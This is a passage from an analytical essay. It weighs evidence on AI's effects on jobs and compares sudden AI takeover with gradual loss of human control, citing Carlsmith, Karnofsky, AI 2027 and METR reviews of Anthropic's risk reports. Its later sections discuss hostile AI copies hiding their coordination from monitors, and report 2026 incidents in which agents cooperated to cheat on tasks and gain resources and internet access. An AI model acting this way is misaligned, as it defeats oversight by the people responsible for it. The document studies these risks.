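The American figures mean that young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. The shortfall was concentrated in jobs where people use Claude to do tasks for them. There was no similar pattern in jobs where people mostly use it to help them work.

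Several other causes are possible. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that remote work gives employers less reason to hire young people. Controlling for remote work narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed American jobs only from 18 percentage points to 15. Controlling for how many workers in each job had been to college cut it from 18 to 9. With controls for education, remote work and interest rates together, the gap was 8 points, which could be due to chance. These results are hard to interpret because AI may be replacing the knowledge that young people bring from college, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

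The two groups of jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the results. Since then, the gap has kept widening, long after interest rates peaked, which makes AI a more plausible cause than it was. AI is a less plausible reason why the gap began in 2023, when models were much weaker and few firms used them.

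The French results look more like people changing jobs less often than like jobs disappearing. Young people's departures from permanent jobs fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. An employer that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so its young workforce would shrink by only five a year. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

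In Canada, hiring fell more in the jobs that AI is least able to do, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were the main cause. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also pointed to American tariffs and changes in immigration.

Nordic studies disagree as well. Norwegian researchers used three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers especially vulnerable, even though 35% of Norway's workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe (Norwegian SciTech News, *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, 2026). In Sweden, young people are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields while older workers' employment is rising, but the overall fall in job advertisements is mainly due to a weaker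 economy (Örebro University, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, 2026).

Even a modest fall in junior hiring could weaken human control in the long run by leaving firms without experienced staff, as at the tax office.

### Call centers

Customer service is among the easiest work to hand to a chatbot. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not done so since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call center jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT appeared they have stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing, which makes a weak economy an unlikely explanation. Of the workers who changed jobs,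 only 10.8% moved to better-paid work such as technical support or software, while half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its outsourcing industry is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But many of these workers do accounting, software or other office work, and the country can gain jobs that richer countries lose. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, even thinks AI is helping offshore call centers expand, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. If AI makes each call cheaper, companies may offer more phone support.

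### How to separate AI from other causes

Researchers could learn more by comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. *Is AI Leaving Young Workers Behind?* (Nurski, 2025) describes one such study, in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring from early 2023. But a firm already planning to shrink might also be keener to try AI. A bank with 400 branches could provide more convincing evidence by giving AI to 200 of them, chosen at random, and comparing hiring in the two groups for three years. Even that would miss customers moving between banks, and employers who stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later.

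DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that AI's net effect on total employment is still uncertain. The studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring and some call center work, but they show no sign that it is displacing people across the economy.

### Is adoption the binding constraint?

In late 2026, adoption rather than capability seems to limit how quickly AI takes on drafting, summarizing and answering routine questions. Models have been good enough for much of this work for some time, and a better model wouldn't help a firm whose AI can't open its customer files.

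AI's ability still limits its use for more demanding work. Epoch AI was eager to automate its own work, but none of the models it tested in November met its standard. AI also can't yet do most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. So if every obstacle to adoption disappeared tomorrow, many people would lose part of their work, but far fewer would lose all of it.

Adoption may stop being the main limit once AI can do the integration itself. If AI agents could scan the small insurer's paper files and write and test the connecting software for $200,000 instead of $2 million, the cost per claim would fall from $100 to $10, and the insurer might well go ahead. Agents could also train the staff and work out which steps of a job to drop. New companies could avoid most of the problem by organizing around AI from the start.

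AI agents can't give themselves permission to use files, and they can't repeal a law or agree to a contract on a union's behalf. As the technical work gets cheaper, waiting for people's consent will account for more of the remaining delay in using AI. That could leave people with a good deal of control, provided they don't treat consent as a formality.

### Delays and lasting barriers

Most of the obstacles at the mortgage lender are delays, which end once somebody has done the necessary work. When the lender has cleaned up its data, the data stay usable and the next system is easier to install. A lasting barrier remains however good the technology gets. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but American rules still require two pilots. Laws that reserve decisions for people are more like the two-pilot rule, as is some customers' willingness to pay extra to deal with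 a person.

While an obstacle to adopting a technology lasts, it can be hard to tell whether it is a lasting barrier or only a delay. Push-button elevators existed by 1900, but passengers distrusted them, and large buildings kept their operators for another half-century. This distrust looked like a lasting barrier. In 1945, a strike by New York's elevator operators and other building workers kept huge numbers of people from their offices, and owners became more interested in doing without operators. Self-service became normal in new buildings during the 1950s.

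When adoption is slow, AI's unused capability can build up until something prompts firms to use it quickly. This might be a strike, a recession that forces them to cut costs, a change in the law, or agents that make AI cheap to install. A few years of little change in employment statistics would therefore be poor evidence that AI couldn't displace people quickly afterwards.

The buildup could also be much larger than it was with elevators, because a firm that has connected its systems to one model can usually switch to a better one with little work. If METR's time horizons kept doubling at their recent rate, a hospital that spent two years preparing its records, contracts and staff for AI could start with a model whose time horizon was about 100 times that of the model it had planned for. Its lawyers and unions would have negotiated their safeguards with the weaker model in mind.

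## What a sudden takeover requires, and which capability comes first

While a hospital spends two years preparing its records and contracts, AI companies may build systems that could take power by force. If those systems had hostile goals, humans could lose control when their gradual loss of influence had hardly begun and most people still had their jobs, skills and votes.

### What takeover arguments assume

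Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. An AI has one when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take complete control of the world. How large a lead it needs depends on the opposition. A system that could have overwhelmed every government in 2014 might fail against governments with loyal AI of their own. The lead also has to be enormous. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had few of them and came nowhere near ruling the world.

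Bostrom listed six skills that could give an AI such a lead if it far surpassed people at them: improving AI, strategy, persuasion, hacking, developing technology and making money. It wouldn't need all six at the start, because an AI that was good enough at improving AI could gain the other five. So the debate about timing is mostly about when AI will be able to do AI research.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, set a lower standard. He looked at systems with three properties:

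- Advanced capability means that the AI outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
- Agentic planning means that it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that its model is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained or lost power over people.

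A program that plays Go plans ahead, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

Carlsmith's systems don't have to be superintelligent, or even match people at everything, and one "system" can consist of many smaller ones working together. He doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger, so he includes some systems that might be too weak to threaten anyone. If he had to name a more precise threshold, he would choose machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would eventually reach roughly that level in a slow loss of control, though Carlsmith thinks the danger of a takeover could begin earlier.

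Capability is only one part of Carlsmith's argument. People must also have strong reasons to build and use such systems, and find it hard to make them safe. Some of the systems must then seek power in harmful ways and succeed on a scale that permanently disempowers nearly everyone. Carlsmith gave each step a probability and arrived at about 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. In the 2021 version, he put the chance that AI would disempower humanity at only 40% even if its pursuit of power had already caused over $1 trillion of damage, because he expected people to correct such a failure more often than not.

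Carlsmith is more confident that people could correct AI that doesn't seek power. He compares the harm it might do to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such damage before it threatened humanity's future. This is a serious challenge to the slow route. However, the comparison leaves out that a company may earn a great deal by leaving AI in charge of its purchasing, whereas nobody earns more by leaving contamination in place.

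### Human-level AI in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the systems are hostile and coordinate with each other, and asks only whether they could win.

Karnofsky estimates the number of copies by comparing the computing needed to train an AI with the computing needed to run it. If training a model takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, the same computers can run 300 million copies for a year once training ends. For a human-level system built around 2036, he estimates several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then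 earn money to rent more computers.

Today's best models are too expensive for this. At the $26.54 per 45-minute task that O'Shei reported for Claude Fable 5.2, one copy working around the clock would cost about $310,000 a year. Running 300 million copies would cost about $93 trillion a year, most of the world's annual output. At a twentieth of that price, as OpenAI claims for GPT-6.2 Astra, they would cost under $5 trillion. These are customers' prices, which may be well above the cost of the computing, and each copy may do the work of several people. Still, Karnofsky's argument seems to depend heavily on how cheap capable AI becomes, as the slow route does.

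*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of AI copies that joined the workforce within about a year, or find a use for most of them outside a few fields. The reply still calls the takeover plausible, because far fewer copies might be enough. Neither essay can give a minimum number.

Coordinating many copies of an AI may be harder than running them. Copies with a common goal can work together well, as Anthropic's 1,000 agents did, but hostile copies would also have to hide their coordination from the people and software that monitor them.

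Events in 2026 suggest that AI agents can do some of this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a succession of groups of agents at OpenAI that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are not neutral, but they link to reports by the companies involved. The incidents are evidence that agents can coordinate against their instructions for a while, but much weaker evidence that they could do so against governments trying to stop them.

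Karnofsky's version also requires AI with a wider range of abilities than Carlsmith's does. Karnofsky's human-level AI can do anything a person working remotely could do, so it could replace most office workers. If a takeover required AI that broad, companies would probably have started replacing office workers with it first, unless the takeover happened very soon after the AI arrived.

### Comparing the two routes

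| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Depth or breadth | AI far surpasses people at a few skills that bring power, or roughly matches them in enormous numbers | AI competes with people across most of the work society needs |
| Peak performance or reliability | AI performs extremely well at decisive moments and avoids mistakes that would expose it | AI makes few enough costly mistakes that employers stop checking its work |
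| Hostile goals | AI seeks power that people don't want it to have | AI can try to do exactly what its owners want |
| Secrecy | AI hides its aims until people can no longer stop it | AI can work in full view |
| Coordination | Many systems act together, unless one is strong enough alone | Firms and governments adopt AI separately, with no joint plan |
| Physical means | AI can overcome armed resistance and keep running afterwards | AI can begin without robots, but needs them to do without human labor |
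| Human cooperation | People fail to respond for long enough, and some may help | Millions of people buy AI and defer to it for years |

An AI could meet either set of conditions without meeting the other. A system that is the world's best hacker and strategist but gets one payroll in ten wrong might be dangerous if it had hostile goals, yet few companies would let it pay their staff. Another system might handle payrolls, insurance claims and building permits cheaply for decades without ever making a plan of its own. It could displace a great many people, but it could not overpower the police.

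A sudden takeover also requires reliability, but of a different kind. A plan with 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time works only about 36% of the time, and a visible failure would alert people to the threat. An insurer, by contrast, can tolerate many mistakes as long as each one costs little.

The slow route requires less AI capability than a sudden takeover in most rows of the table, but it depends much more on people not resisting. Voters have years to object, and Jedlička's backlash could come at any point. In a sudden takeover, people may have only days or months to respond. Karnofsky compares the warning signs to those before a revolution, when people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

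An AI that seized a country before robots could keep it running would also have to make people work, as human conquerors do, and those people could sabotage the work or revolt.

### The case that AI research comes first

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is the best-known story in which AI automates its own development before most other work. By March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that writes software better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September, a stronger system also does the research, and superintelligence follows within months, while most people still have jobs.

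The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and builds safer systems. In the other, hostile AI cooperates with people until 2030 and kills them only after it has a large robot economy. Even in the second ending, a superhuman system spends more than two years being useful before it acts, and people build much of what it needs.

Later revisions changed the dates but not the order of events. In December 2025, the group behind the scenario published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than before, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their own forecasts part of the way back toward the earlier dates, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected.

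Several assumptions support that order. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, many of its results come back within hours or days, and AI companies can test new systems on their own work before anyone else has access. They also have a strong reason to do so, since a company that speeds up its research can overtake its rivals. The last assumption is that better AI leads to still better AI.

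Paul Christiano explained that last step to Filan in 2021. At the time, the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system was halving roughly every year. This makes little difference while AI does little of the world's work, because twice as many neural networks driving cars don't produce much more of anything. But if a company's AI does the work of 1,000 researchers, halving the cost lets the same computers do the work of 2,000. Progress then speeds up if those 2,000 can halve the cost again in six months, and slows down if the remaining discoveries are so much harder that the next halving takes two years.

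*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in August 2025, predicts that superintelligence will follow quickly once AI has the general abilities of a person. One commenter objected that AI might be about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and all remote jobs for several years before it became far better than them. The world would be very different by the time superintelligence appeared, with a huge supply of AI workers that could help make it safe, or that had already replaced most office staff.

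### The case that broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the opposite order. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written for Epoch AI in March 2025, they argued that AI would change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work rather than research. They estimated that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity since the late 1980s. Much of the rest came from giving workers more machines and buildings.

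Erdil and Barnett also thought research would be hard to automate fully. A medical scientist reasons about data, but she also prepares samples, repairs equipment, supervises assistants and persuades hospitals to take part in trials. AI that could do her whole job would already have most of the skills needed for other jobs. On this view, people would see mass automation before AI took over scientific research, and long before it could seize power. Erdil and Barnett soon afterwards helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this forecast.

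The argument is more convincing for medicine than for AI research, which involves no samples and little equipment that a researcher has to touch. The economic part also doesn't establish which kind of work will be automated first. Even if research adds less value than all other work combined, an AI company could automate its own research first because it has ready access to that work.

### How far computing limits research

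The disagreement depends mainly on what happens when a company has plenty of researchers but no more chips. AI researchers learn a lot from experiments, which take computing time however fast the researchers think.

Suppose a team takes ten days over each experiment. People spend four of them planning, writing code and interpreting the results, and the chips run for the other six. AI that did the human part instantly would make the team only 1.7 times as fast. AI could speed the team up more by choosing better experiments. If it also learned 2.3 times as much from the same amount of computing, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with the best experts in TasteVal, the team would go almost four times as fast.

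The elasticity of substitution, which measured how well remote work could replace in-person work, can also measure how well research labor can replace computing. Suppose the two have equal weight and AI multiplies a company's research labor by 100 while its chip supply stays the same. Research becomes only about twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as fast with an elasticity of 1, and about 30 times as fast with an elasticity of 2.

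Nobody has measured this number well. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from the spending of four AI companies. They got opposite answers depending on whether they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If small experiments teach researchers most of what they need, a company can run a huge number of them on its existing chips. But if a discovery has to be shown to work on the largest models, every important test uses much of the company's computing power.

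*AI 2027* accounts for this limit. Its 50,000 sped-up programmers make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, and the stronger system that follows makes it about 50 times as fast, limited mainly by computing power for experiments. If that system made progress only 5 times as fast and the rest of the story stayed the same, AI research that takes months in the story would take years. In those years, companies could use existing AI in many other jobs, which would bring the story much closer to the one Erdil and Barnett expect.

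### What the evidence from 2026 favors

So far, AI has advanced faster in coding and AI research than in general paid work. Yudkowsky and colleagues say AI reached the hacking ability of a national government in March 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos model. A month earlier, the best AI agent could complete only about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Hacking is on both Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists of skills that bring power, so at least one such skill arrived well before broad competence at ordinary jobs.

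AI has since improved quickly at freelance work, although it still fails most projects. Part of the gap between freelance work and coding or AI experiments may come from how researchers measure ability, because a computer can often score coding and AI experiments. Agents did much worse on research assignments from OpenAI employees, where success is less clear, than on METR's tests.

AI companies also seem to have sped up more than the economy around them has changed. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026). A company can also speed up by hiring people and buying chips, so the doubling doesn't show how much of the work AI did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of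 AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. The employment studies show no comparable change in the wider economy.

This pattern fits the research-first view better than the other one. It doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, because people still direct much of the research and their claim is about when AI can do it without people. AI could double or triple the speed of research, and a shortage of chips could then keep it at that speed for years.

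AI research could also speed up dangerously before AI fully automates it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. One reason was that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate AI research while people still did part of the work. The choice between "research first" and "everything else first" may therefore be too simple, because a company could reach takeover-level AI several years early while its staff still hold every research job.

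### METR's reviews of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody gave them. It first argues that the models were unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. It then argues that serious misalignment was unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop most of the resulting harm. The report calls successful mitigation only "somewhat likely" in the worst case, in which a model was misaligned throughout and nobody knew it.

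METR staff reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

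If this is right, AI still could not take over by July 2026, even though it could already hack at the level of a national government, so one outstanding skill was not enough. The review also suggests that the main protection against a takeover was AI's limited ability, and this protection weakens whenever a company releases a better model.

In November, METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence for this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors.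 METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

How long the protection will last is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become able to topple states or overpower humanity. Anthropic's own report lists a related limitation, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. By contrast, a government can watch a gradual loss of control develop in its payroll records and hiring figures. If takeover ability comes first, it may therefore come with less public warning.

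### How the routes could join

Wide use of AI can make a takeover easier without any improvement in AI. A system that nobody uses has to gain access to money, machines and officials before it can do much harm, but one that manages payments and advises ministers already has that access. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, simply because it is profitable. Carlsmith notes that the skills that bring power change with society and technology. For example, skill at negotiating with software brings much more power in a country where software signs the contracts than in one where people do.

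People might also struggle to take such access back. Christiano told Filan that AI systems doing nearly all the work could seize the means people would use to give that work to someone else, like dishonest employees who control the hiring of their replacements.

Wide use of AI doesn't always help an attacker. If many companies and governments rely on different AI systems loyal to them, a hostile system has to defeat those too. Karnofsky thinks a world that deploys little AI could in many ways be more dangerous, because a single hostile system could copy itself with little competition for computing power. The effect of wide use therefore depends on whether the widely used systems would resist a takeover or join it. Copies of one model that share a hidden flaw would offer much less protection than the same number of different systems.

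A takeover could also cut the gradual loss of control short. The tax office loses its skills over 20 years, as its assessors retire. If AI became able to seize power in the third year and did so, nearly all the assessors would still know how to assess taxes, but that knowledge wouldn't help them. A takeover requires hostile goals as well as ability. If the first AI capable of one were aligned, the gradual process would continue with much better AI, and the tax office might replace its assessors far sooner.

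A failed attempt could have the opposite effect and make people take work back from AI. The incidents of summer 2026 were a mild version of this. Cotra reports that afterwards, to improve safety, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed the part of training in which models learn by trial and error. But this change gave customers no particular reason to stop using AI.

Protecting against a sudden takeover can even add to the gradual loss of control. No human staff could read everything that thousands of AI agents do in a day, so Anthropic relies partly on automated monitoring of how its own employees use its models. This monitoring makes it harder for a hostile system to act in secret, but it also leaves part of the supervision of AI to software. The better that software works, the less practice people get at supervising AI themselves.
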